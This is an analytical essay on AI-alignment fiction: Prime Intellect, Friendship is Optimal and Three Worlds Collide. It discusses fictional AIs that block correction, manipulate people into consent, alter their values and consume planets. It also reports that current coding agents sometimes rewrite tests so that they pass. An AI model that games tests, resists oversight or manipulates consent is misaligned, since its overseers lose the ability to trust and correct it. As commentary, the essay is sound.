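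Prime Intellect has a supergoal, but a bad one, so the diagnosis of missing supergoals doesn't quite fit the story. In chapter 7, Williams has Lawrence call the Three Laws Prime Intellect's "very reason for existence", and the First Law overrides any passing request. Separating an AI's purposes from its tasks would help only if someone also got the purposes right.

### A world with nothing to do

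Caroline, young again and unable to die permanently, becomes a Death Jockey, one of a group who arrange painful deaths for themselves for sport. She also takes revenge on AnneMarie, the nurse whose theft of her painkillers led to the overdose, by driving her insane. AnneMarie now does nothing but stimulate the pleasure centers of her brain.

Williams explains the emptiness by saying that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that people enjoy finishing a task because it changes them. He had seen this in casinos, where card counters who had mastered blackjack could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. *Technical Background*, another note to the novel, compares a spear with a crane. A hunter's spear eventually breaks and he has to make another, so his skill stays useful. A crane makes the next project easier, and Prime Intellect is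 like a crane that puts up every building and never breaks. Williams calls the point depressing and says he didn't really agree with it when he wrote the book, but he still thinks it deserves consideration.

The novel itself gives some reason to doubt it. Lawrence tells Caroline that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death. They still bring their world down without consulting anyone, even though he warns her that everything may freeze forever.

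Caroline and Lawrence reverse the Change by lowering a ratio that Prime Intellect uses to make decisions. It divides the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and if the result falls below one, it has to act. For reversing the Change, the ratio was once 37. It fell to about 12 when AnneMarie went mad, and it is 4.6 by the time Caroline sees it. She argues that people like AnneMarie are no longer human, that given eternity everyone will end up that way, and that the Change will therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. The ratio drops to 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees, and it drops to 1.002. Then he asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating his pleasure center. The ratio reaches 0.999 and the system collapses, leaving the two of them alone on Earth.

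Caroline changes Prime Intellect's view of who is human and what counts as a death, without persuading it to care about anything new. The First Law then compels it to act. Her complaint that people have nothing to work for matters to Prime Intellect only because she presents this as a reason why they have stopped being human.

### Scoring three worlds

A rough score based on the first two laws, for a town of 1,000 people over one year, subtracts 100 points for each death and 1 point for each order the machine disobeys. The machine can choose among three worlds. As a helper, it treats the sick who ask and otherwise leaves people alone. As a guardian, it also stops them from doing anything dangerous. As a keeper, it makes them immortal and does everything for them, refusing only the few who tell it to stop. The fuller score in the last column adds one point for each person who has something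 worthwhile to do. All the figures are invented.

| World | Deaths | Disobeyed orders | Stated score | People with something worthwhile to do | Fuller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 4 | 0 | −400 | 900 | 500 |
| Guardian | 1 | 30 | −130 | 500 | 370 |
| Keeper | 0 | 10 | −10 | 50 | 40 |

The keeper ranks best and the helper worst on the stated score, and the fuller score reverses that order. A machine with the stated objective gives purpose no weight at all, rather than weighing it against safety and choosing safety. It would therefore take purpose away from all 1,000 people to avoid disobeying a single order.

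The reversal depends on how much weight purpose gets. Here, a hundred people with something to do count for as much as one life. If each person with something to do added less than about a quarter of a point, the original ranking would stand, and someone who thinks death is by far the worst thing that happens to people could defend the keeper. The fuller score also leaves things out, such as pain, so a machine that maximized this score might keep people in agony as long as they were alive, obeyed and busy.

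### The burning building

The novel's content has limited its use as an introduction to these ideas. On its front page, Williams warns of "extreme depictions of acts of sex and violence", and according to the publisher's description on LibraryThing's page for *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Caroline forgets her emptiness only in "violent and profane exhibitionism". A teacher could hardly assign it to a class. *Value is complex and fragile*, a short explanation for newcomers, takes its example from an essay by Yudkowsky instead.

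*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified result occurs. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so you scan a photograph of her and set it to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

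The pump has an Emergency Regret Button to guard against disasters, and it treats any future in which you press the button as almost worthless. This rules out only disasters after which you press the button, so it doesn't stop a burning beam from falling on you as you reach for the button.

If you had also forbidden explosions, your mother might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. You could forbid that too, but Yudkowsky argues that the patches would never end, because each one records only one of the enormous number of judgments you would make if you saw the results. You want her alive, unburned and not traumatized. You would sacrifice the family dog to save her, but would rather not. *Value is complex and fragile* makes the same point with a cake recipe that has to mention leaving out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

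A human rescuer needs no such list, since she would never think of blowing up the building. "Get my mother out" sounds like a safe request because people silently discard the terrible ways of carrying it out. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it contains less than a whole human morality. He argues that the only safe genie would share all your standards of judgment, so you could tell it to do what you should wish for, and you wouldn't even need to make that wish.

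### A hundred and seven precautions

In Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), a programmer wants his AI to make people happy. He thinks hard about how that could go wrong and tries to prevent it with a list of 107 precautions, including a ban on tampering with people's minds.

Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell on Mars with a beautiful woman who was created five minutes ago. The AI, which appears as a withered figure, tells him that he will not age, his injuries will heal, nobody can kill him and he can live on cake. It has also learned that men and women don't make each other as happy as partners designed for the purpose would. Since it is not allowed to alter anyone's mind, it has sent all the men to one place and all the women to another, and created new companions for both groups. Stephen will not see his wife or daughter again for a very long time.

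The precaution against changing minds has made matters worse. An AI that could edit people might have adjusted husbands and wives to suit each other, which would be horrible in its own way. This AI leaves their minds alone and rearranges everything else. It can predict every argument Stephen will make and knows how people would have wanted it built, but it says it "was not programmed to care."

Some readers thought the new world sounded rather good, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. This is awkward for him, because the story works as a warning only if readers agree that something important is missing. Others complained that Stephen thinks only of his wife and never of female friends or colleagues, as if women mattered to men only as partners. That criticism is fair, but it also supports the story's argument, because even an author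 trying to show what such an AI would overlook missed some of it himself.

### Where the argument can fail

These stories support a warning about AI only if the AI's objective leaves out something important, the AI is powerful enough to reach outcomes nobody thought of, and nobody can correct it. Each of these conditions is open to dispute.

A builder might avoid writing an incomplete objective by having the machine learn what people value from people, since it might pick up much that no list would include. Williams doubts that anyone will ever write an AI line by line, as Lawrence does. He expects people will have to educate such machines in something like a childhood, and that their makers won't understand them well enough to install Lawrence's numerical laws. Readers can also ask whether today's AI systems resemble Prime Intellect at all, and the same question arises for *Friendship is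 Optimal*.

The usual version of this objection is that an intelligent enough machine would know what we meant. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 saying he had never denied this. His claim is about how much information an AI's goals would have to contain before it wanted the right things, and the AI in *Failed Utopia* illustrates the difference between knowing and wanting. But if a machine already understands human values, its builders might be able to direct its goals at that understanding without spelling the values out, and the length of the list of values would matter much less. The difficulty would then be in connecting the goals to the understanding, which the burning building example does little to explain.

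The need for power is easiest to see in the Outcome Pump. Suppose that without the device your mother has about a 90 percent chance of staying inside, 5 meters from the center, a 10 percent chance that a firefighter carries her 50 meters away, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 200 meters. The device multiplies each chance by the probability that it lets the outcome stand. If that probability rises with the cube of the distance, the firefighter saves her about 99 percent of the time. If it rises with the tenth power, the explosion becomes about ten times as likely as the rescue. The wish in both cases is for her to be as far away as possible, but she dies only when the device favors distance strongly enough to make the explosion likelier than the rescue. Yudkowsky's conclusion that no wish is safe is therefore too strong for a weak device. A bad objective can give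 good results when it is pursued weakly, so a system's good behavior so far is not enough reason to trust it.

Prime Intellect's power comes from invented physics. Williams considers this a better criticism of his book than any flaw in the machine's goals, since even a superintelligence can't use forces that don't exist. He expects a real superintelligence to level off well below Prime Intellect's power. He takes little comfort from that, and cites his own story *Passages in the Void*, in which machines as friendly as anyone could want let humanity die out by mistake. This danger differs from Prime Intellect's because those machines would have welcomed a correction.

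Lawrence has several chances to correct Prime Intellect. He could have edited it after the shooting, tested it for longer or gone down to the basement, so a skeptic can say that the novel is about one vain man's negligence. But the Regret Button suggests why more careful people might also fail. If an optimizer can foresee that someone will stop it, and that would lower its score, it has a reason to prevent it. Prime Intellect keeps Lawrence out of the Debugger because of what he might do there.

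The obvious remedy is to make accepting a shutdown part of the objective, as the programmer in *Failed Utopia* does. One of his 107 precautions is that the AI must die once 90 percent of humanity has asked it to. When it meets Stephen, the figure is 89.8 percent, and he adds his own request. Soon afterward the AI vanishes, as its maker intended. It has had only a short time to act, but it has already moved Stephen to Mars, where he walks out of his cell onto grass.

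## Values satisfied in one fixed form: Friendship is Optimal

CelestAI, the AI in Iceman's 2012 novella *Friendship is Optimal*, has a much better objective than Asimov's laws. It has to satisfy people's values, which cover whatever they care about, including the sense of purpose that Prime Intellect's laws left out. The trouble is that it must do this "through friendship and ponies."

In *Friendship is Optimal*, Hasbro, the toy company behind *My Little Pony*, wants an online game for the cartoon's unexpected adult fans and hires a studio called Hofvarpnir. Its head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI researchers. Loki, the AI in her previous game, had begun to show signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down. She thinks somebody will soon build a worse one, so she uses the Hasbro contract to build a safe one first. Her new AI, CelestAI, plays Princess Celestia,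 the ruler of the cartoon's kingdom of Equestria, and gets to know every player. It then invents a way to upload people's minds into the game, which destroys their bodies, and starts persuading everyone to move there for good. Most people agree. A few decades later nobody is left outside, and CelestAI turns the Earth, the galaxy and then other galaxies into computers to run Equestria.

### What each part of the objective permits

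Iceman doesn't use a formula, but one makes the parts easier to see. Roughly, CelestAI looks for the world *w* with the highest total

Σ S_h(*w*), added up over every *h* in H, with *w* in P.

S_h(*w*) is how well the world *w* satisfies the values of person *h*. H is the set of everyone who counts as human, and P is the set of worlds made of friendship and ponies. Another rule forbids CelestAI from uploading anyone or altering anyone's mind without that person's consent.

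CelestAI is very good at satisfying people's values, whereas a cruder machine would only stimulate their pleasure centers. David, a lonely young man, becomes a unicorn named Light Sparks. CelestAI gives him the ability to walk on four legs and could give him a complete knowledge of magic in the same way, but he has to learn magic from nothing, almost certainly because he likes working things out. The game awards points for satisfaction, and David notices that an epiphany has earned him four times as many points as a good round of sex. He wonders whether it really made him four times as happy.

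Most people lose less from the restriction to P than one might expect. CelestAI adjusts new arrivals so that they find ponies attractive, but otherwise tries to keep the changes small. Ponies are vegetarian, for example, so it grows plants that taste of meat for those who miss it. If someone's best possible life would score 100 and her best life as a pony 97, she loses only three points. But no argument could persuade CelestAI to restore them, because it compares pony worlds only with other pony worlds. The novella makes a running joke of this by having CelestAI keep correcting its own sentences to add "through friendship and ponies."

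The consent rule is the weakest part. According to the TV Tropes page *Friendship is Optimal*, it requires people to say the right words, but not to understand them or be sober. Lars, a colleague of Hanna's who cares mostly about money and status, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at an upload center, apparently because the equipment has put much more alcohol into his blood than one beer would, and he agrees to upload. He also complains that arranging events until people have no real alternative is coercion, and CelestAI replies that this isn't coercion under the definition it was given.

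Lars hates being a pony. After a miserable month, he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, and he asks why it didn't lead him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realizes that it has just done so.

Requiring consent protects people fairly well from human persuaders, who get tired, guess wrong and can't rearrange a stranger's whole life, but much less from a machine that can keep looking for an approach that works. If each attempt has half a percent chance of success, independent of the others, a thousand attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one yes. CelestAI understands psychology well enough to need far fewer. The rule still constrains it, though. When the last man on Earth refuses every offer, CelestAI lets him die, of natural causes or otherwise, before it starts taking the planet apart.

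CelestAI gives no weight to anything outside H. Hanna had to tell it what a human is, and her definition seems to depend on the structure of the brain. In a distant galaxy, CelestAI finds a six-limbed species that fits the definition and persuades its members to upload too. Other intelligent species don't fit, so it turns their planets into raw material, much as aliens lost their worlds because of Prime Intellect's definition. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that the ponies CelestAI creates count as much as humans. If CelestAI simply maximized the sum of all scores, it could do better by filling the universe with easily pleased ponies than by spending years on someone like Lars. But it creates ponies mainly as company for uploaded people, so it must give some priority to people who already exist, which the slogan doesn't mention.

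Yudkowsky's argument about the burning building suggests that an objective with anything missing leads to disaster, but in *Friendship is Optimal* the damage depends heavily on where the mistake is. The silly and unnecessary requirement about ponies leaves most of a good life intact. The AI wipes out whole civilizations because of a definition of "human" that would look reasonable in a legal document. A programmer checking Hanna's work would probably have worried more about the ponies than about that definition.

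### Is it good for the people inside?

The best case for Equestria begins with its first arrivals, many of whom are dying. A girl named Rachel runs away from an abusive mother to an upload center and becomes a filly named Almond Tart. Nobody in Equestria ages, and an accident that would otherwise be fatal leads only to some pain and a trip to the hospital. CelestAI provides challenges for anyone who values difficulty, which addresses Williams's fear that people who could have anything would be left with nothing to do. After hundreds of millions of years, most people show no sign of boredom. CelestAI even lets a few people die, if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

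The alternatives to CelestAI are also bad. While she is spreading, a depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that comes close to releasing a plague that would twist every face into something like a smile. CelestAI destroys the other AI, deletes Hanna's research from every website she can find, and persuades the programmers who could repeat Hanna's work to upload. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the science fiction setting Eldraeverse, calls this humanity "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with everyone else who tampers with such machines, because most people survive as minds recognizably descended from their old selves. The writer would still have preferred tighter consent rules and some ethical constraints.

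That is a strong argument for preferring CelestAI to the plague, but it does little to justify Hanna's decision, because she was rich enough to build an AI without a toy company's theme. The novella hints that she foresaw most of what would happen and chose it as the best outcome she could get. That would make her more farsighted than Lawrence, but not obviously more entitled to decide for everyone.

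Opponents can first point to who people spend their time with. Each uploaded person lives in a "shard," a region of Equestria that CelestAI has designed around that person. David's has about twenty mares for every stallion, and Lars's has closer to a hundred. David's partner, Butterscotch, was a character he befriended in the game when another pony was harassing her. When he uploads, CelestAI gives her a full mind of her own and revises parts of her past. She is happy with him and consents to everything, but CelestAI designed her to. David's human friend James runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only some of the time.

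John David Pressman, a writer on AI who discusses the novella in his essay *Varieties of Doom* (2025), suggests an explanation for why CelestAI creates these ponies when it could keep everyone company itself. In his view, people would resent spending eternity next to a mind that was better than they were at everything, and they tolerate human geniuses mainly because the geniuses are somewhere else. Friends designed for each person let people forget that CelestAI is behind everything they see. This seems right about the psychology, and it suggests that Equestria's friendships are there partly to keep people from noticing something they would mind.

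How much that matters depends on whether a person can be badly off without ever feeling it. On one view of welfare, David's life is as good as it feels. On another, people are worse off if something they want to be true, such as that their friends chose them, is false, even if they never learn it. CelestAI is supposed to satisfy values and not just feelings, so it ought to follow the second view. Butterscotch is a real person who loves David, which satisfies part of what he wants, but nobody in his shard could have turned him down.

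CelestAI's treatment of Lars is harder to defend, because it changes the values it is meant to satisfy. Suppose his life as a pony scores 30 by his original values and 95 by the edited ones. CelestAI counts the 95. A defender can point out that Lars asked for the edit, and that people often try to change their own tastes, for instance by learning to enjoy exercise. But CelestAI had planned the month before his request to bring it about. If a machine can arrange for people to consent to new values, an instruction to satisfy their values hardly limits what it may do to them, since it can always choose values that are easier to satisfy. Only the consent rule protects people's existing values, and it is too weak to do so. David, on the other hand, would quite possibly have chosen Equestria sober and fully informed, and the worst one can say about his treatment is that CelestAI exploited his loneliness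 to hurry him.

People who don't upload get little from this. Workers in essential but unsatisfying jobs are among those who upload, so services fail for everyone who stays behind, which gives them another reason to upload. Anyone who thinks an upload is a new person with old memories must conclude that CelestAI has killed nearly all of humanity and replaced them with contented copies.

### Readers on both sides, and the sequels

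In *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon and its fans, Gwern Branwen reports that readers split about evenly between seeing the story as a utopia and seeing it as a particularly horrifying dystopia. This is his impression, not a survey result, and the reaction he gives as typical doesn't fit either camp: "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it's better than our world today." TV Tropes lists the story's admirers under "Misaimed Fandom" because some of them needed someone to explain that it was cosmic horror and not wish fulfillment.

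Their reaction is understandable, because Iceman describes David's pleasant new life at length and says comparatively little about the aliens. The ponies help too. Few readers from outside the fandom had wanted to be one, so they could consider someone else's idea of heaven with some detachment, and many found that they would accept it anyway. That is useful evidence about the objective. If half the audience would accept the result, CelestAI has captured far more of what people value than Prime Intellect did.

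Iceman let other writers use the setting, known as the Optimalverse, and set up a group for them on FIMFiction. Several of their stories develop what the original covers least. Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* follows Síofra, a middle-aged woman enchanted by the game who has to work out what uploading would mean and whether she can trust CelestAI. One commenter thought it filled a gap, since the novella hadn't shown how an ordinary player gets drawn in far enough to consider leaving the world. The early comments echo the larger dispute. One reader found it unnerving that the game pronounced Síofra's name perfectly on first meeting, and another replied that games were supposed to work that way. Someone who seems to be Iceman conceded there that the original is flawed because CelestAI would naturally speak differently to each person, and in the novella it doesn't.

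In *Always Say No*, by Defoloce, most people have already uploaded. According to TV Tropes, the hero, a former American soldier named Greg, helps CelestAI reach people who are now willing to do so. *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (Skyros, 2015) follows Ryan Szilard, an outsider who suspects that Hofvarpnir is building a general AI and gets caught up in a conflict in which he learns things about himself he would rather have ignored. Both stories show Equestria from outside, whereas the original is mostly about how people enter it.

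By 2019 a fan press wanted to print the most important of these stories in one volume. As the press's editor explains in *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021), almost everything readers nominated was a novel, including *Caelum Est Conterrens*, Eakin's *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* and two books by pjabrony. The original story was too short to meet the press's minimum of 50,000 words. The editor and Iceman settled on *Badge Granted*, a collection of fifteen works by fifteen authors that came to a quarter of a million words. So a warning about AI has become a setting that many people enjoy, although some of the writers clearly find it frightening.

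### Iceman's retraction

In November 2023 Iceman disavowed *Friendship is Optimal* as a guide to the future. By then the most capable AI systems were large language models, which learn by predicting text. Iceman argued that they work "nothing like" CelestAI because they have no utility function of the sort Yudkowsky's theories had led people to expect, and they aren't agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world over time. Iceman also argued that they learn human values from what people have written, so programmers don't have to define them.

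CelestAI and language models are built differently. Hanna writes down a goal, along with definitions of "human" and "consent," and CelestAI searches for whatever satisfies them. A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the numbers slightly whenever it predicts the next piece badly. To predict what a frightened patient or an angry customer will write next, the model has to learn a good deal about what people want. The developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good behavior. Throughout this process, nobody writes a definition of "human" that the model could misapply, as CelestAI does in another galaxy.

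Iceman, a former donor to Yudkowsky's institute, had been moving toward this for some time, and with some bitterness. In LessWrong comments (collected under *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*), Iceman complained that the institute had spent a decade on decision theory that looked irrelevant if AI came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks. To Iceman, deep learning systems seemed unlikely to "FOOM," or improve themselves to superhuman ability very suddenly. The usual training method also seemed unlikely to produce a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

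Others replied that Iceman had forgotten when a sudden takeoff was supposed to happen. It couldn't begin until AI systems could develop their own software without close help from a skilled programmer, and in 2023 they couldn't. On this view, the absence of a takeoff wasn't yet evidence either way.

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* is a short work of community fiction, a dialogue in which two characters with comic Russian names argue about values. Simplicia remembers despairing over the problem in 2009, because human desires seemed "the tiniest pinprick" in the space of possible utility functions. Language models have made her more hopeful, and she thinks any philosophy that would have ruled them out should be reconsidered. Doomimir replies that he never said language models were impossible. He disagrees with her about what they imply, because a system can know what people value without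 caring about it.

CelestAI is a good example of such a system, which weakens Iceman's point about text. It learns what David wants by watching him and later by reading his brain, not from a list Hanna wrote, and it understands human morality. Hanna wrote by hand only the instructions about whose values to satisfy, in what form, and with what permission. A machine that learns values from text gets the easy part of CelestAI's objective without anyone having to specify it, but its builders still have to settle the parts that went wrong in the story.

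### Pressman's reply

Pressman calls the retraction premature, although he says he explores similar ideas himself. In his view, *Friendship is Optimal* is horror in name only and mostly makes readers long for pony heaven, or for something like Prime Intellect's world. He thinks it belongs to a body of writing that taught the rationalist community to expect either heaven or hell from AI, and to treat everything in between as an unstable stage on the way to one or the other.

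Pressman's claim about readers goes further than the evidence. Pressman offers no survey, and Branwen's even split means that about half of readers recoiled. But a reader can recoil and still long for the good parts, as Branwen's typical reader does, and Pressman is surely right that the novella presents very few middling outcomes. Its rival AIs either fail or would ruin everything. Pressman expects a drabber future, in which machines gradually replace people as soldiers and workers, birth rates keep falling, and no government sees a reason to reverse the trend. None of that requires a superintelligence, and someone who had learned about AI only from this fiction might not recognize such a future as a danger.

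He also takes one of the story's predictions seriously. He thinks people are more likely to end up living on an allowance from a machine and inventing games with its help than to keep control of the economy as investors. He also worries that AI may come to meet every human desire better than another human could. This worry applies however the machine works inside, since even a language model with no utility function could be better company than David's friends.

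Iceman's own views on that point fit the novella's more cheerful side. When someone in a LessWrong discussion of AI partners asked whether they were really good for their users, Iceman replied, "Compared to what alternative?" and added that many lonely men were already suffering. CelestAI makes the same argument for uploading David, and it has the same weakness, since the answer depends on whether anyone is also working on the alternative.

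### The retraction in 2026

AI systems are now agents, contrary to earlier claims. They carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and debugging software, and they sometimes cheat. When asked for a program that passes a set of tests, an agent will occasionally rewrite the tests or write a program that only returns the answers the tests expect.

This looks a good deal like literal optimization. The tests are meant to show whether the program works, and the agent makes them pass without making it work. Iceman was right that nobody has given it a utility function in CelestAI's sense, yet the behavior appears anyway. Training that rewards high scores can apparently produce a habit of pursuing scores even when that defeats their purpose.

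Learning to game programming tests is still far from having a single goal that governs everything a system does. CelestAI pursues the same objective in a chat with Lars and in the conquest of a galaxy. An agent that games programming tests may not pursue anything similar when it helps someone with a tax return. Researchers can sometimes fit one consistent utility function to a language model's choices across many scenarios, but this doesn't establish that the model has such a goal. Animals often choose more consistently than people do, and nobody concludes that they plan to remake the world. On present evidence, Iceman's claim about utility functions still holds as an account of how these systems are built, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

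The claim about values is also partly right. Current models have learned a great deal about what people want. An agent trained on so much human writing has presumably learned that a programmer who asks for a working program wants one, yet it sometimes cheats anyway. That fits Doomimir's side of the dialogue, but most of the time what a model has learned about human wishes clearly does guide its behavior, or nobody would use it.

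The condition that Iceman's critics named for sudden self-improvement is now much closer to being met. AI systems can write and test software with far less help from a skilled programmer than they needed in 2023. Evidence from that year that deep learning doesn't "FOOM" is therefore little help in predicting whether it will.

Unlike today's developers, Hanna could write a rule into an AI and rely on it. CelestAI exploits every gap in the wording of the consent rule but never breaks it, even when only one man is left on Earth and breaking it would gain CelestAI the planet. Developers can now train a model to respect a refusal and test whether it usually does, but they can't yet install a rule that is certain to hold.

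## Minds with other values: Three Worlds Collide

Prime Intellect and CelestAI do harm because someone wrote their goals badly, but the conflict in *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's 2009 first-contact novella, arises because three intelligent species have evolved different moralities. Each species horrifies at least one of the others. Yudkowsky says in his introduction that he wrote the story to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics." Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A naturalistic account explains this using only ordinary facts about the world and the creatures in it.

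### The Babyeaters

A human research ship goes to investigate a nova and meets an alien ship that has come for the same reason. The aliens transmit an enormous archive of their culture, which a program roughly translates. By the end of the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew have learned from it that the aliens have children by the hundred and eat about 99 percent of them. The children can talk, and they run away and protest. Their crystal brains resist digestion, so they take about a month to die.

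The crew's psychologist traces the Babyeaters' custom of eating their children to their ancestors, who had far more young than they could feed and raised them in shared pens. A tribe did better if it thinned out the pen, but each parent did better by sparing its own children, so the tribes began to treat merciful parents as traitors. Honor, friendship and loyalty later grew out of the same emotions, and the Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children." The Babyeaters now have the technology to limit births, but they don't want to.

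The Babyeaters are admirable in other ways. They have had no wars since they adopted science, which taught them that an opponent might have made an honest mistake, although they first killed everyone who rejected the scientific method. When they learn that humans don't eat their young, they send a long poem urging humans to start. In it they argue from what they take to be universal principles, for instance that eating most of one's children speeds up evolution and so helps a species survive. The crew notice that the Babyeaters could evolve even faster by breeding thousands of children but have never done so, and the Babyeaters were eating children for millions of years before they knew about evolution.

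Some of the crew want to destroy the alien ship and come back with an army to rescue the aliens' children, though nobody can say what humans would do with those children once they grew up and wanted to eat their own. Akon, the commander, refuses to attack because the aliens haven't fired on him. He sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if neither does.

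### The Super Happies' offer

Then a third ship arrives. Its species exchanges thoughts through sex and feels whatever others feel. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and unhappy love among themselves, and their name for themselves translates as the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People. Human suffering hurts them, and they want it to stop. Akon protests that people choose to live this way. Their spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, answers that human children don't choose it, because a child in pain has no philosophy about it and only wants it to end. This shakes Akon, who later wonders why doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger.

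The Super Happies are strong enough to do as they like, but they propose a trade in which all three species change. The Babyeaters may keep eating their young, who will still run and scream but will no longer be conscious at that age. Humans and Babyeaters must give up pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. In return, the Super Happies will learn humor, make art that humans enjoy and come to want more complicated pleasures. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Super Happies will have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious.

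Akon admits that this is more than his own side was going to offer the Babyeaters. His crew's best plan had been to alter the children, sterilize the adults, and imprison or kill any who resisted, with nothing in return. He says he is inclined to accept. The Babyeaters have already turned the Super Happies down, so the Super Happies destroy the Babyeater ship and leave to change that species first.

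### Two endings

In what Yudkowsky calls the Normal Ending, Akon's crew take the agreement home. A quarter of them kill themselves, as do many people on Earth, and some parents kill their children. The Super Happies have already carried out their part of the bargain, so when they come back, their ships look beautiful to humans. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain for the last time and goes aboard. The chapter ends with the line "And he lived happily ever after," which is literally true.

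In the True Ending, the ship's Confessor stuns Akon. The Confessor's job is to keep the commander sane, and he has sworn never to lead, but he knows Akon is honest and would keep his word. The engineer has learned from the Babyeater archive that an ordinary ship can make a star explode, which closes the wormholes attached to it. Blowing up the star where the ships met would protect humanity, but it would keep the Super Happies away from the Babyeaters, who would go on eating conscious children. So the crew return to the colony of Huygens, their last stop before the nova, and destroy its star. The Super Happies can still reach the Babyeaters but can't follow the humans to Earth. Fifteen billion people die after less than four hours' warning, which isn't enough time to evacuate a tenth of the planet's children.

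Yudkowsky made this ending depend on his readers. He evidently wrote the comment on the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, promising that the second ending would become the true one only if someone suggested the solution. He used a harsher version of the same device six years later in HPMOR's final exam.

Yudkowsky gives readers plenty of reasons to doubt that the "True" ending is the right one. Nobody asks the people of Huygens whether they agree to it. Humanity escapes by deceiving a species that doesn't lie, after Akon has spent the whole story trying not to be the first to betray anyone. In the last minutes, the Confessor remarks that people can kill billions if they only have to press a button and feel sure they are right.

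The endings differ in whose values are used to judge the outcome. In the first, the altered humans will be glad of what happened to them and will regret only the suicides and the infants they didn't eat. In the second, the crew judge that future by the values they have now. As the blast approaches, the engineer chooses not to ask the Confessor to stun him, because he reasons that if hurting is such a crime, the Super Happies are right.

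### A bargain with something for everyone

It might seem that a species should accept any deal that improves things by its own standards. Suppose each species scores the proposed changes by its present values, with leaving everyone alone scored as zero. The figures are invented, and the Babyeaters here are more open to a trade than the ones in the story.

| Change | Babyeaters | Super Happies | Humans |
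|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters eat only children who aren't conscious | −30 | +50 | +40 |
| Humans and Babyeaters lose pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | −5 | +20 | −25 |
| Super Happies acquire humor, art and more complicated pleasures | 0 | −5 | +10 |
| Humans and Super Happies eat infants who aren't conscious | +40 | −10 | −15 |
| Total | +5 | +55 | +10 |

All three species gain from the deal, but the humans can still have good reason to refuse it. The Super Happies will rescue the Babyeater children whatever the humans do, so the humans still get the 40 points in the first row if they destroy Huygens and escape, as they do in the True Ending. The deal would give them 10 points, so the True Ending is better only if they count the fifteen billion deaths at Huygens as a loss of less than 30. If they count the loss as 25, for example, they end up with 15 points, but at 35 they end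 up with 5 and should accept the deal.

Some people would refuse even then. They might believe that nobody may remake their minds without permission, whatever the consequences, and the table can't represent a rule like that as a loss.

The humans' gain also depends on their caring what the Super Happies are like, because they gain nothing without the 10 points for the Super Happies' new tastes. One commenter on the story saw no reason to make major concessions so that another species would have romance.

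The totals also don't show that the Super Happies gain the most from the bargain. Each species has its own scale, and doubling every number in the Super Happies' column would describe the same preferences. The Lady 3rd wants to "combine and compromise the utility functions" of the three species, which requires an exchange rate between their scales. She would have to choose that rate even if she knew everything about what each species prefers.

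### What "right" refers to

When Akon asks whether humanity took a wrong turn, the Confessor tells him that the aliens are no evidence either way. The Babyeaters try to do "the baby-eating thing to do" and the Super Happies do the Super Happy thing. Neither species is asking the question humans ask, even if the translator renders one of its words as "should."

Yudkowsky had already made this point in a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, in August 2008. The Pebblesorters care above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, so a heap of 7 is correct and a heap of 8 is not. A heap of 1,957 is incorrect too, but to see this one has to notice that 1,957 is 19 × 103. The Pebblesorters can therefore be wrong about heaps and can learn from one another.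 They also argue about whether a very intelligent machine would build correct heaps. Such a machine could recognize a correct heap but might not want to build one, just as most humans who know about primes don't want to spend their lives sorting pebbles.

The argument behind both stories goes roughly as follows.

1. Reasoning tells a mind what is true and what its actions will lead to. It doesn't make the mind prefer one result to another. (This is close to the orthogonality thesis.)
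2. When people call an act right, they are applying a particular standard, which human values fix. It includes such things as happiness, fairness and freedom, and people can be mistaken about what it implies.
3. The Babyeater word for "good" applies a different standard.
4. A Babyeater who calls eating children "good" in his language and a human who calls it wrong in hers can therefore both be correct.
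5. He could come to understand exactly what she means, agree that eating children is wrong in her sense, and go on doing it without any error of reasoning.

The human doesn't have to let the Babyeater go on eating children, because her standard applies to suffering wherever it happens. The Confessor is even glad to have met the Babyeaters, since their children would have been dying anyway and now someone can help them.

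The variety of possible rational agents was new to some readers. One commenter on *The Super Happy People*, the third chapter, knew that two of them could disagree but hadn't realized there could be so many kinds.

### Is this relativism?

Yudkowsky's account differs from relativism, which holds that an act is right if it accords with the standards of the group that does it. Under relativism, humans would have no complaint against the Babyeaters, and eating children would become right if a drug made everyone on Earth want to do it. Yudkowsky's account implies neither. The drug would change what people want and perhaps how they use the words "right" and "wrong", but eating children would still be wrong in the sense we now give the word, just as 9 wouldn't become prime if the Pebblesorters came to like it.

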